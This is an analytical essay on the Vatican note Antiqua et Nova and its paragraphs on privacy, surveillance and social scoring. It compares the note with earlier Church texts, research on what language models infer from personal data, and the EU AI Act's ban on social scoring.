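# The Vatican note Antiqua et Nova on AI, privacy and surveillance

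## The note and earlier Catholic teaching on privacy, 1965 to 2024

*Antiqua et Nova* (Latin for "ancient and new") is a Vatican note on artificial intelligence dated 28 January 2025. Two departments of the Vatican's central administration issued it jointly: the Dicastery for Culture and Education, and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith. Roughly the first third of its 117 paragraphs compares human and artificial intelligence. The rest discusses ethics, and paragraphs 90 to 94 concern personal data, surveillance and social scoring, which means using AI to evaluate people by their behaviour, characteristics or history.

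The Church had recognised a right to privacy decades before Antiqua et Nova. Footnotes 166 to 170 of the note cite the texts it relied on, nearly all from between 1965 and 2024. These texts vary more than the wording of paragraph 91 suggests. Some protect a person's good name, others protect confidences or integrity of body and mind, and only a diplomatic statement from 2022 deals with personal information as such.

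### Who issued the note, and with what authority

Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, prefect of the Vatican's doctrinal dicastery, signed the note first. Less than ten months earlier, he had presented the dicastery's declaration on human dignity, *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), which supplies the central idea of the note's paragraphs on privacy. Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça signed as prefect for culture and education. Armando Matteo and Paul Tighe, one secretary from each office, also signed. Pope Francis approved the text at an audience with the four of them on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication.

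Catholic News Service reported in *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document* that popes and Vatican bodies had followed AI for more than forty years by the time the note appeared. Much of the note collects what Francis had already said. The essay *AI and the Vatican* lists his speeches on the subject from 2019 onwards, including a 2023 address to a meeting called the Minerva Dialogues. The note's passage on social scoring comes from that address and his peace message for 2024.

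The dicasteries wrote chiefly for people who hand on the faith: parents, teachers, pastors and bishops. They also hoped to reach others who think technology should serve the human person and the common good. Regulators are not part of the main audience, though the note assigns them a task in paragraph 93.

A note ranks below an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from a pope, such as Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on AI. How far below is harder to say, because notes reach the pope by different routes. In February 2024 the doctrinal dicastery issued another note, *Gestis verbisque*, on the words and materials that a valid sacrament requires. Its members had approved the text unanimously in plenary assembly before Francis did. *Dignitas Infinita*, a declaration, took five years and several drafts (reviewers found the first unsatisfactory), and the members approved it about a month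 before Francis did. The closing formula of *Antiqua et Nova* records the papal audience but no such vote.

Francis's approval places the note within the magisterium, the Church's official teaching. Filipović, in an essay also titled *Antiqua et nova*, classes it as a doctrinal note. But the dicasteries make modest claims for it. They offer "reflections", describe the practical part as a contribution to dialogue that does not attempt to be exhaustive, and set no penalties.

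That practical part, "Specific Questions", covers ten subjects, with privacy seventh, between deepfakes and the environment. By the dicasteries' own description, then, the paragraphs on privacy, 90 to 94, illustrate general principles. Much of their authority comes from older texts cited in the footnotes, some of which outrank the note, including a constitution of an ecumenical council and an encyclical.

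### The right to privacy, from the Council to the United Nations

The right to privacy comes from the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. (Footnote 167 also cites Leo XIII, writing in 1891, but for a sentence about dignity.) Paragraph 26 of *Gaudium et Spes* (1965), the Council's constitution on the Church in the modern world, lists what everyone needs for a truly human life. The list begins with food, clothing and shelter, followed by the freedom to choose a state of life and found a family, education, employment, a good reputation, respect, appropriate information, and freedom to follow an upright conscience. It ends with a right "to protection of privacy and rightful freedom even in matters religious".

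*Antiqua et Nova* quotes a right "to safeguard privacy", which is the wording in paragraph 1907 of the Vatican's *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, not in the Second Vatican Council's text. The note seems to draw on two translations, since it calls human dignity "exalted" in paragraph 48 and "sublime" in paragraph 91, but the difference does not affect its argument. It matters more that the Council's phrase pairs privacy with religious freedom. The note connects the two in paragraph 90, which raises concerns about surveillance of believers, but it does not cite the Council for the connection, and paragraph 91 quotes only the half about privacy.

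Gaudium et Spes (1965) does not define privacy, identify who threatens it or explain when it must give way, and its list of rights includes a right to information that could easily conflict with it. Paragraph 27 lists the gravest offences against human beings, from murder and slavery to attempts to coerce the will, but does not include intrusion into private life. A line in paragraph 28 bears more closely on the inner life, stating that only God can search hearts and that people must therefore not judge one another's inward guilt. Antiqua et Nova does not use this line in its paragraphs on privacy.

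John Paul II's address at Puebla, Mexico, is an unusual source among those in the footnotes. John Paul II (1979) spoke to the bishops of Latin America and denounced political abductions and the torture of dissenters. He said that people violate dignity on the individual level when they disregard freedom, the right to profess a religion, physical and mental integrity, essential goods or life. On the political level, they violate it through unlawful coercion, torture or the denial of participation. Neither of the two passages that the dicasteries cite mentions privacy, so the speech is weak evidence that the Church had affirmed a right to a private life. The dicasteries evidently cited it for the part about integrity, because paragraph 91 sets private life beside the defence of body and mind.

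Canon 220 is much more solid. It is part of the 1983 *Code of Canon Law*, which governs the Church's internal life, and it forbids anyone to illegitimately harm another's good reputation or injure "the right of any person to protect his or her own privacy". Footnote 168 also cites canon 23 of the parallel code for the Eastern Catholic churches. According to Horta Espinoza's *Diritto all'intimità* (2007), the privacy clause was added to the draft only in 1982, just in time for promulgation.

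The Latin noun in canon 220 is *intimitas*, and the English summary of Horta Espinoza's article translates the right as a right to "interiority". The dicasteries use the same word in paragraph 90 for a person's inner life, so the Latin may be closer to their concern than the English "privacy". The canonist Tomasz Jakubiak complains that Church legislation gives no uniform definition of what the canon covers, so this similarity in wording is only limited evidence.

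Canon 240 better shows how the inner life can be protected in practice. It forbids a seminary ever to ask for the opinion of a student's confessor or spiritual director when deciding whether to put him forward for ordination or dismiss him. The people who probably know most about his conscience therefore have no say in the decision. Antiqua et Nova does not cite this canon, which seems a missed opportunity.

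Canon 221 lets members of the Church defend their rights before its tribunals. Canon 223 requires them to consider the common good and the rights of others, and lets Church authorities direct how they exercise their own rights. These canons do not give anyone a claim in a civil court against a company or a police force.

The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, dates from 1992 and approaches private life through the ethics of speech. Paragraph 2477, in the USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (the edition of the United States bishops' conference), sets out three ways to wrong a person's reputation:

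- Rash judgment is assuming a neighbour's moral fault without sufficient foundation, even silently.
- Detraction is disclosing someone's real faults, for no valid reason, to people who did not know of them.
- Calumny is harming a reputation with falsehoods.

A footnote there cites canon 220. Paragraph 2489 of the Vatican's online *Catechism of the Catholic Church* lists respect for privacy among the sufficient reasons for keeping silent, and adds that nobody has to reveal the truth to someone who has no right to know it.

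Detraction shows that the Church's concern with reputation extends to true information. A person can commit rash judgment without telling anyone anything, just by drawing an unfounded conclusion. This is the closest these older texts come to addressing inference, though rash judgment covers only moral fault and concerns one neighbour judging another.

Antiqua et Nova omits two nearby paragraphs that would arguably have suited it better. Paragraph 2491 requires a "grave and proportionate reason" for divulging damaging private information about someone. Paragraph 2492 sets out a general duty of reserve about private lives and condemns media interference in the lives of public figures to the extent that it infringes their privacy and freedom. Paragraph 2492 is closer to the note's "undue intrusion" than either paragraph cited in the footnote.

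Francis (2020) discussed privacy in a digital setting in *Fratelli tutti*, an encyclical on fraternity. He complained in paragraph 42 that "the right to privacy scarcely exists" and that people's lives are under constant surveillance. He went on to describe people combing over one another's lives online, often anonymously, and peering into every detail while keeping the people themselves at a distance. The paragraph laments this loss of respect but proposes no remedy. Francis does not mention large economic interests until three paragraphs later, where he accuses them of subtle control and of manipulating consciences. *Antiqua et Nova* quotes his complaint about privacy in paragraph 92, directly after a sentence about AI's power to infer behaviour and thinking from small amounts of information, so a reader could easily suppose that he had AI in mind rather than people prying into one another's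 lives.

Two years later the Holy See, the Church's central authority and diplomatic representative, argued that states have a duty to address the complaint. On 24 October 2022 Archbishop Gabriele Caccia spoke to the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly about the abuse of communications technology (Vatican News, 2022). He argued that respect for dignity in cyberspace obliges states to protect citizens from intrusive surveillance and to let them safeguard their personal information from unauthorised access (Holy See Mission, *Thematic Discussion on other disarmament measures and international security*, 2022).

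This takes up one sentence of a speech that otherwise deals with online expression, attacks on hospitals and power plants, and the digital divide. Caccia did not explain what makes surveillance intrusive, or address the fact that states, which he wanted to shield people from it, often carry it out themselves. The dicasteries quote him only in a footnote.

Side by side, the texts protect different things and place the duty on different people.

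| Text | What it protects | Against what | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gaudium et Spes* 26 (1965) | Privacy, reputation, religious freedom | Unspecified | Society as a whole |
| John Paul II at Puebla (1979) | Freedom, religion, integrity of body and mind | Coercion, torture | Individuals and civil powers |
| Canon 220 (1983) | Reputation, privacy | Illegitimate harm | Everyone subject to Church law |
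| Catechism 2477 and 2489 (1992) | Reputation, confidences | Unfounded judgment, needless disclosure, falsehood | Anyone who judges, speaks or answers a question |
| *Fratelli tutti* 42 (2020) | Respect for private life | Exposure and prying online | Nobody in particular |
| Holy See Mission at the UN (2022) | Personal information | Intrusive surveillance, unauthorised access | States |

### Dignity as the common ground

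The dicasteries connect this assortment through the idea of dignity, which in Catholic teaching is the worth every person has by being human. In paragraph 91 they describe it as holding "in all circumstances", and footnote 166 cites *Dignitas Infinita* for the phrase, which appears there in a quotation from Francis. Cernuzio reported in *Cardinal Fernández* (2024) that the declaration was to be titled "Beyond any Circumstance".

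Fernández's office admitted in the declaration that people use the word "dignity" in conflicting ways, and it distinguished four senses. People have ontological dignity because they exist and God wills, creates and loves them, and they cannot lose it. Moral dignity depends on how people use their freedom, and those who do grave evil can lose it. Social dignity concerns living conditions, so calling extreme poverty "undignified" does not reproach the poor. Existential dignity concerns how people experience their own lives, for example when they have a serious illness or an addiction.

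The declaration puts ontological dignity first because, if other people conferred dignity for someone's gifts or qualities, they could also take it back. It therefore locates dignity in what a person is, using a classical definition of the person as an "individual substance of a rational nature". On this view, an unconscious patient who is not reasoning at all still has full dignity. The doctrinal office maintains that reason alone can recognise this, so it can press the claim on non-believers, and it adds the religious ground that God created human beings in his image. Someone who accepts neither ground would need another reason to think that dignity can never lapse. The Vatican has not softened this position since, and its *Quo vadis, humanitas* (2026) again describes dignity as a gift that no one constructs or acquires.

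A convicted fraudster may have lost moral dignity but keeps ontological dignity, and with it whatever claim to privacy follows from being a person. Surveillance cannot diminish ontological dignity either, so a government that reads everyone's messages fails to respect a dignity its citizens still have. Deciding how closely a prison may monitor the fraudster's telephone calls also requires a rule about purposes and limits. On this, the texts in the footnotes offer little more than single words, "illegitimately" in canon 220 and "intrusive" at the United Nations.

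## What the note says about personal data, inner life and surveillance

The older texts affirm a right to privacy but explain little about why a person needs it. *Antiqua et Nova* argues in paragraphs 90 to 93 that privacy matters because personal data gives whoever holds it knowledge of a person, and that knowledge can become power. The note then offers a test for surveillance.

### From relationships to power

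The argument starts a long way from data. In paragraph 18 the dicasteries describe human beings as "ordered by their very nature to interpersonal communion", and add that people learn with others and through them. Paragraph 90 carries this into the digital world in roughly six steps:

1. Human beings are relational by nature.
2. The data that people generate can therefore count as an "objectified expression" of that nature.
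3. Such data carries personal and relational knowledge as well as bare information.
4. As more of life becomes digital, this knowledge can amount to power over the person.
5. Some data concerns public parts of a life, but some touches a person's interiority, "perhaps even their conscience".
6. Privacy therefore guards the boundary of the inner life, and with it the freedom to relate to others, speak and decide without undue control. It also helps to protect religious freedom, because surveillance can serve to control believers and how they express their faith.

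The dicasteries do not explain "objectified expression". One plausible reading is that data preserves an interaction between people as an object. A phone call, for example, ends when two people hang up, but the phone company's record of it remains, and strangers can copy, search and sell it. Whoever holds the record can learn about the relationship without having taken part in it.

*Antiqua et Nova* explains interiority better in paragraph 107, where it quotes the Second Vatican Council on the human heart as the place where God awaits people and "where they decide their own destiny in the sight of God". The inner life in this sense is where a person makes up her mind as well as where she keeps her secrets, which helps to explain why the sixth step moves so quickly from the inner life to freedom. The Vatican press office labelled the Italian version as the text and the English version as a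 translation. The Italian word here is *intimità*, which is closely related to the Latin noun in canon 220, so the link to canon law is easier to see in Italian than in English.

Suppose an app logs the location of a woman's phone every few minutes, and the company behind it keeps the log. Each entry is only a time and a pair of coordinates. Together, the entries place her in a church every Sunday morning, which suggests a belief, and at a fertility clinic on three Tuesdays, which suggests a decision she may still be making. They also show whom she worships with and who treats her. If her employer buys the log, it learns something she chose not to tell it, and it could deny her a promotion without giving the reason. If she finds out about the log, she may start leaving her phone at home or stop going to church.

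Deleting her name from the log would not protect her much. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that four time-stamped locations are enough to single out 95% of the people in mobile phone datasets. The religious half of the example is plausible too. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) cites a news report that the US military bought location data from many sources, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads.

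The employer could also draw false conclusions from the log. The woman may go to church only to sing in the choir, and she may have been driving a friend to the clinic. The dicasteries write as though data yields knowledge, but a false inference gives the employer just as much power over her. *Data and Dignity* (Mladin, 2023), an essay for the British religion and society think tank Theos, covers this case better. It objects that companies and states claim to know people who have no meaningful power to confirm or correct that knowledge.

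### Why neither property nor consent is enough

Antiqua et Nova does not mention ownership of personal data or consent to its use in paragraphs 90 to 93, although many proposals for protecting such data rely on one or the other. It does require informed consent in paragraph 74, on medicine.

On the argument of paragraph 90, selling the woman's log would change very little, because the buyer would have the same power over her as a thief. Yet if she owned the log, she could sell it, and a buyer who paid a fair price would have done her no wrong. Floridi (2016) argues in *On Human Dignity as a Foundation for the Right to Privacy* that the "my" in "my data" is the "my" of "my hand", not of "my car". Personal information helps to make people who they are, so Floridi wants privacy to rest directly on dignity and not on a right such as property. The dicasteries also base privacy directly on dignity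 in paragraph 91.

A more practical weakness of consent is that people cannot easily tell what they are giving away. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 adults in the United States short comments from which a language model could infer one personal attribute, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants were only slightly better than chance at guessing which attribute a model could infer. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the comment to block the inference, and 28% of the rewrites succeeded. The comments were synthetic, so people might do better with their own messages. But these participants mostly failed even when they knew what to hide, and consent forms rarely include that information.

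Viljoen thinks even perfect consent would fail, because companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another and apply the results to everyone who shares the relevant trait. In LPE Project's *data governance for a society of equals*, Viljoen imagines agreeing to let Google collect her data, under ideal consent or even for a wage. The data places her in groups (woman, millennial, cat lover), and others can use it to profile and act on people in those groups who never agreed to this.

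Strickler's interview *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions* gives a clearer example. Adam uploads a picture of his tattoo. The authorities use it to identify the tattoo as a gang's, then detain Ben, who has the same one. Any ownership right over the picture, or dignity-based right to control it, would belong to Adam, so Ben would have no say in how it is used.

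Viljoen and the dicasteries both call data relational, but the dicasteries mean people's relationships with friends, neighbours and God, while Viljoen mostly means a relation between strangers whom a database has sorted into the same group. Adam and Ben have never met, and Adam's picture shows nothing about Ben's relationships, so the argument of paragraph 90 gives Ben little support. He has a better claim under paragraph 93, where the dicasteries condemn surveillance aimed at restricting other people's freedom.

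Viljoen would let democratic institutions decide how to produce and use data, because individual rights cannot represent effects on a whole population. This is a fair criticism of an account that begins with each person's inner life. Still, a majority could vote to track everyone who attends a particular mosque. Viljoen, whose standard includes equality as well as voting, would presumably reject that too, but a dignity that holds "in all circumstances" gives a more direct reason to refuse.

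*Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the Comillas pontifical university in Madrid, comes closer to what paragraph 90 needs. It defends "data personalism", the view that personal data come from the person and carry that person's rights with them, so nobody should trade them like ordinary goods. It concludes that protection should not depend on consent alone, and that some uses should stay off limits even when people have nominally agreed to them. The dicasteries never explicitly draw that conclusion, though it seems to follow from their argument.

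### Trivial data and secret watching

The fifth step divides data into public and intimate kinds, and the sixth bases its conclusion on intimate data. A record of which bus someone caught therefore has no obvious protection, even though the third and fourth steps, about knowledge and power, also apply to it.

Paragraph 92 suggests a solution. If AI can infer how people behave and think from very little data, trivial data becomes intimate once someone analyses it. Mladin reports, for instance, that a phone's motion sensors alone can indicate the holder's health, age and emotional state. But this solution makes almost all data sensitive, and the dicasteries offer no way of ranking it. It also does not help Ben, because the problem with Adam's picture has nothing to do with Adam's inner life.

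*Antiqua et Nova* is less clear on whether it objects to collecting data or only to misusing it. The English text leans towards misuse. It says that privacy protects people from "undue control" and warns that surveillance "can also be misused" against believers. On that reading, a company that stored the woman's log and never opened it would seem to do nothing wrong. The Italian is less lenient, because it says that digital surveillance can be "used" (*usata*), rather than misused, to control believers. The fourth step also objects to power, which the company has as soon as it holds the log. Paragraph 41 insists that the means of pursuing a goal matter morally as well as the goal, which would rule out at least some ways of gathering data for a good purpose. The best reading is probably that collection always needs a justification and that misuse is a further wrong, but the note does not commit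 to it.

Floridi raised two relevant objections in 2016, before the note was written. One is that a Christian account of dignity cannot ground privacy, because reading someone's letters does not harm their creation in God's image, and Augustine thought that good people had nothing to hide from God or from others. The dicasteries have a decent answer, since they hold that a breach of privacy fails to respect a person's dignity without damaging it. And if only God may judge the heart, as the Council taught, God's knowledge of it does not entitle other people to look into it.

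Floridi's other objection is harder to answer. Accounts based on autonomy explain why people who know they are being watched become less free, but not what is wrong with watching that nobody notices. If the woman never learns of the log and nobody acts on it, she worships, speaks and decides as before. The dicasteries could still complain that the company has power over her or has treated her with disrespect. Floridi's own solution is stronger. He holds that information partly constitutes a person, so every breach affects the person. The dicasteries could hardly adopt this view in full, since in paragraph 94 they refuse to identify a person with a set of data.

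### How much AI can infer from a little data

In paragraph 92, *Antiqua et Nova* makes a factual claim that advances in AI make it possible to infer patterns in a person's behaviour and thinking "from even a small amount of information". The Italian wording, *una minima quantità* (a minimal amount), is stronger. The paragraph cites no evidence for the claim, and its only footnote is to *Fratelli tutti*. Research from 2025 and 2026 partly supports the claim.

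*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could tell Republicans from Democrats from what people wrote about other subjects. The researchers used posts by 3,511 Debate.org members, who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users, whom they labelled by their standing in two partisan forums. They scored the models by F1, which accounts for both wrong guesses and missed cases. Random guessing gets about 0.5.

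On Reddit, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.606 on non-political material when it saw a user's comments from only one forum. The score rose to 0.799 when the researchers combined its guesses across forums and counted only those it was most confident about. A modest number of writing samples therefore revealed much more than one did. On Debate.org, the combined score was 0.742 for posts about religion, almost as high as the 0.750 for posts about politics, while posts about sport, music and fashion revealed less. This fits the dicasteries' concern about believers well. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do better.

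Party allegiance is a fairly coarse fact about someone's thinking. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) came closer to people's inner lives. They asked 108 people to record a one-minute diary entry about the most significant event of each day for about two weeks. Six language models read the transcripts, which averaged about 120 words each, and rated the speakers for traits such as negative emotion, detachment and impulsiveness.

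The models' average ratings correlated with people's self-reports at 0.42 when the researchers compared one person with another, and at 0.28 when they tracked the same person from day to day. Squaring those figures gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 18% and 8%. The ratings therefore captured real information from under half an hour of speech, but fell far short of mind reading. The researchers had also asked people to describe how they felt, and most data trails don't include such descriptions.

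Other results are weaker still. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared several models' guesses with people's answers to a short personality questionnaire. The best model's correlation was 0.052 for the item "is reserved", and no model's was above zero for the item about being outgoing. The researchers suggest that people do not always show such traits openly in what they say.

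Lermen and colleagues studied a different task, identifying the person behind an anonymous account. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave a summary of each user's profile to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226, or 67%, and about nine in ten of the names it offered were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, because their owners were not trying to hide.

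In another experiment, they took Reddit users who discussed films, split each user's activity into two profiles, and had a system match the halves. With 90% of its guesses correct, as before, the system matched 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose halves shared ten or more.

The dicasteries were therefore right that personal data can reveal a person's inner life, but imprecise about how much data it takes. A single remark or film usually reveals very little. Dozens of remarks can reveal a person's politics and sometimes their name, but they are only a weak guide to personality and mood. Lermen and colleagues add, as paragraph 92 does not, that the agent relied on clues a skilled investigator would also have recognised, so the main change is the cost. Investigators once reserved this effort for important targets, but investigating anyone now costs only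 a few dollars. Even weak inferences matter at that price. A correlation of 0.42 is a poor basis for judging the woman in the example, but an insurer could still profit from using it to sort a million customers, and the mistakes would harm many of them.

### The test for surveillance

In paragraph 93 the dicasteries accept that AI can have legitimate uses, but they call surveillance unjustifiable if it aims to exploit people, restrict others' freedom, or benefit a few at the expense of the many.

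The test depends on purpose, which makes some cases easy. A government that films a congregation to frighten people away from Mass fails it, and so does a lender that tracks desperate customers to charge them more. The test is harder to apply to surveillance that has a respectable purpose but bad effects. For example, a city might install cameras outside a mosque to deter attacks and unintentionally drive worshippers away. Read literally, the test also prohibits too much, because police who follow a kidnapper aim to restrict his freedom. The dicasteries presumably mean the "legitimate freedom" of paragraph 91, but someone then has to decide which freedoms are legitimate.

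*Antiqua et Nova* says regulators must watch for overreach in surveillance and ensure transparency and public accountability. The next sentence differs between the Vatican's English and Italian texts. The English says "those responsible for surveillance" must never exceed their authority. The Italian refers to those in charge of *tale controllo* ("such control"), which may well mean the regulators, since the text has just called them *enti di controllo*. Only the English clearly limits the people who carry out the surveillance.

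Paragraph 93 mentions neither states nor companies, but its terms apply to both. The wording about authority best fits police forces and ministries, since a company that tracks its customers usually relies on a contract and has no public authority to exceed. The ban on benefiting a few at the expense of the many fits companies better. In paragraph 46 the dicasteries also ask for rules that hold "all legal entities" accountable for their use of AI, with safeguards for privacy, so they clearly meant to include businesses.

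Antiqua et Nova is more direct about companies in paragraph 53. It objects that a few powerful firms control the main applications of AI, and that no one person can oversee the vast datasets involved. It says this leaves accountability unclear, and fears that someone could manipulate AI for personal or corporate gain, or to steer public opinion in an industry's favour. The paragraph ends with a warning about "forms of control as subtle as they are invasive", a phrase that Francis quoted from a 2018 synod of bishops and that predates current chatbots. Paragraph 53 adds to paragraph 93 because a regulator who examines surveillance systems one at a time could approve each of them and still miss the power of a firm that runs dozens.

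Antiqua et Nova states in paragraph 67, which concerns employers, that current approaches to AI can strip workers of skills, "subject them to automated surveillance" and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks. The paragraph defends workers' sense of agency and does not refer to the later paragraphs on privacy, but it is the best evidence that the note's objection to surveillance extends beyond intimate data. A scanner that times a warehouse worker's every movement reveals nothing about her conscience, but she still has to work at the machine's pace. Whether the scanner fails the test in paragraph 93 depends on whether the employer is exploiting her or only keeping track of parcels, and the note does not define exploitation.

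Antiqua et Nova names no specific systems, countries or companies in paragraphs 90 to 93. It does not mention facial recognition, spyware or the trade in location data, and it does not call for a ban on any surveillance technology. In paragraph 100, by contrast, it repeats Francis's call to prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapons. For surveillance, it rules out certain purposes but no particular tools. That keeps the text from dating quickly, but it gives legislators little to write into a statute.

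The most serious gap is that the note gives no rule for weighing security against privacy. Suppose that police investigating a murder ask a phone company to identify every phone within 200 metres of the scene. The records might lead them to the killer, but would also expose several hundred other people, some of whom were visiting a clinic or a place of worship. The police have none of the three aims the note forbids, and telling them not to exceed their authority leaves the question to whoever sets the limits of that authority. A rule would need to take into account how serious the crime is, whether a narrower search would be enough, and what happens afterwards to the records of innocent people. The dicasteries could have started from one of the *Catechism* passages they left out, which requires a proportionate reason for disclosures.

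## What the note says about social scoring, and how law treats it

Antiqua et Nova turns from surveillance to social scoring in paragraph 94. The paragraph's definition of social scoring covers groups as well as individuals. The rest of the paragraph, in the Vatican's English text, consists almost entirely of two 2023 quotations from Pope Francis.

### Where the words come from

The longer quotation comes from a speech of 27 March 2023 to the Minerva Dialogues, an annual meeting in Rome where scientists, engineers, business leaders, lawyers and philosophers discuss digital technology with Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists. According to the Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the "Minerva Dialogues" meeting* (2023), the Dicastery for Culture and Education, one of the two offices behind the note, organised the meeting.

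Francis (2023), in the *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, spoke about inequality before he discussed algorithms. He accepted that rewarding merit and effort has a sound basis, but he objected to treating wealth as earned and poverty as the fault of the poor when people start with unequal money, schooling and connections. His warning about algorithms comes immediately afterwards, which suggests he feared that scoring people would mean judging them for a bad start in life. *Antiqua et Nova* omits this context.

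The shorter quotation comes from *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), the pope's message for the 2024 World Day of Peace, whose audience includes heads of state and government as well as believers. Francis listed judgements that AI might come to make: whether someone is reliable enough for a mortgage, suits a job, is likely to reoffend, or should receive asylum or social assistance. He then warned that pervasive surveillance or "social credit systems" could establish a ranking among citizens. The dicasteries quote his refusal, two sentences later, to let anyone identify a person's uniqueness "with a set of data".

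### Four objections

Paragraph 94 runs together four objections to scoring, and they need different remedies.

One objection to social scoring is that a person is more than their data. Francis argued in the peace message that algorithms offer only "statistical approximations" and that something always escapes measurement. Credit scoring is a good example. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes a case about SCHUFA scores, which German lenders use. The EU's Court of Justice found that the scoring assigned people to groups with comparable characteristics and predicted each person's conduct from the group's. The score leaves out whatever makes an applicant unlike the group. A lender could fairly answer that it is only estimating whether the applicant will repay, not describing who he is. That answer is weaker if the score affects other parts of his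 life, or if nobody will consider what it omits.

Francis also complained that organisations often collect the data "surreptitiously". Openness would address much of that complaint, although explaining a score to someone does not change it. In a later case, *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the same court held that people can demand meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind an automated score.

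The third objection is that social prejudice can contaminate the data. In the Netherlands, automated risk profiling of people who claimed childcare benefits contributed to disproportionate enforcement against them. Better data and testing could reduce this problem, though, and a well-tested algorithm may be less biased than the official it replaces.

No improvement in the data would answer the last objection, which is that past behaviour should not cost people the opportunity to change.

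### When the score is right

Suppose a bank receives loan applications from 1,000 people who each defaulted on a debt eight years ago. Its model uses only repayment records that the applicants know about, and gives each of them a 20% chance of defaulting again. The bank lends only to people whose risk is below 10%, so it refuses all 1,000. If the model is accurate, 200 of them would have defaulted and 800 would have repaid had they received loans.

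One of the 800 has held a steady job for six years. Nobody spied on him, the records are unbiased, and 20% is the correct figure for people with his history. Still, the bank has used an old debt to refuse him a loan, when repaying one would show that he has changed. If every other bank buys the same score, they will all refuse him and his record will never improve. An employer who rejects someone for an old theft conviction does something similar, since many people prove they are reliable by holding a job.

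Any cut-off misjudges some people, so misjudging the 800 does not by itself explain what the bank did wrong. Francis's point also covers the other 200. They too are able to change, even if most of them won't, and their dignity does not depend on their conduct. The Catechism's account of detraction, the wrong of needlessly revealing someone's real faults, rests on a similar idea, that true information can still be wrong to use in some ways.

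The bank could reasonably reply that it lends other people's money, and that 200 defaults would cost its other customers something. Francis's sentence also doesn't clearly require the bank to lend. He objected to using past behaviour "to deny" someone the opportunity to change, which would still allow a smaller loan, a guarantor, or a rule that ignores defaults after a set number of years. All of these take the past into account but still give the applicant a chance to change.

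A ban on every use of past behaviour would be unreasonable. Judges consider previous convictions when they pass sentence, lenders look at repayments, and a school should refuse to hire a teacher who has abused children, even if the teacher deserves a chance to change. Francis accepted rewards for merit, which also depend on past behaviour, and people have to know about a wrong before they can forgive it. So Antiqua et Nova must be objecting to records that count indefinitely or are used for purposes they have little to do with. It does not specify how long a record should last or who should decide, and a credit law has to settle both questions.

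### "Cautious" and "cannot allow"

In the quotation from the Minerva address, Francis first said that "we should be cautious about delegating" judgements to algorithms, which implies that some delegation is acceptable. Three sentences later he was stricter, saying that "we cannot allow" algorithms to restrict the respect owed to human dignity, to make that respect conditional, or to exclude mercy, forgiveness or the hope that someone will change.

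The caution and the prohibition are consistent if the caution applies to the decision to use a score and the prohibition applies to the score's effects. On this reading, the bank may use its model as long as a loan officer can hear about the six years of steady work and overrule the 20%. An automatic refusal with no appeal would be wrong even if the bank had chosen the software carefully. The peace message gives this reading some support, because Francis complained there that automated systems lack "different levels of mediation".

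The standard is still hard to apply. If an officer has the power to overrule the model but never uses it, mercy is available only in theory. And a model programmed to ignore old debts might well lead to more lenient decisions than a tired officer would make.

The Vatican's translations also differ slightly. In the English, the sentence about past behaviour stands alone and reads like a separate rule. The Italian joins it to the previous sentence with *tanto più che* ("all the more because"), and the Spanish does much the same, so in those versions it reads more like a further reason for caution.

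### The EU's narrower ban

Article 5(1)(c) of the European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some social scoring. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, five days after the date of the note. The Act's preamble shares some of the note's reasoning, saying that social scoring may violate people's dignity and exclude certain groups. The first draft, from 2021, covered only scoring of people's "trustworthiness" by or for public authorities. Legislators dropped both limits, so the final ban also covers companies.

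As the Future of Privacy Forum explains from the European Commission's guidelines, a practice is illegal only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people over a certain period of time, based on their social behaviour or on personal characteristics that it knows, infers or predicts.
3. The resulting score leads to worse treatment, either in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or in a way that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. One of the two is enough.

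The score need not be the only cause of the treatment, so a company cannot avoid the ban just by having an employee sign off on what the system recommends. The ban can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another acts on it. It does not cover one-off ratings from a single context or most scoring of companies.

The note's definition includes roughly the first two conditions only, and leaves out the period of time. It therefore covers much ordinary scoring that the EU permits, as some of the Commission's examples show.

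| Practice | Does the note's definition cover it? | Does the EU ban it? |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's AI scores borrowers on relevant financial data | Yes | No, if the treatment is proportionate |
| A car insurer's AI sets premiums by how customers drive | Yes | No, if the premium matches the risk |
| A welfare agency's AI estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or from social media activity | Yes | Yes |
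| A life insurer's AI uses a customer's bank spending data to refuse cover | Yes | Yes |
| Passengers rate a driver, and no AI analyses the ratings | No | No |

The EU ban would probably do little for the man with the old debt. His repayment record comes from the same context as the loan, so he would have to argue that refusing him a loan over an eight-year-old default is disproportionate. He would have a better case against an employer who bought the score to screen job applicants, because repaying a loan has little to do with most jobs. The ban restricts the use of scores in unrelated contexts or to justify disproportionate treatment, but it does not require anyone to consider whether the person has changed.

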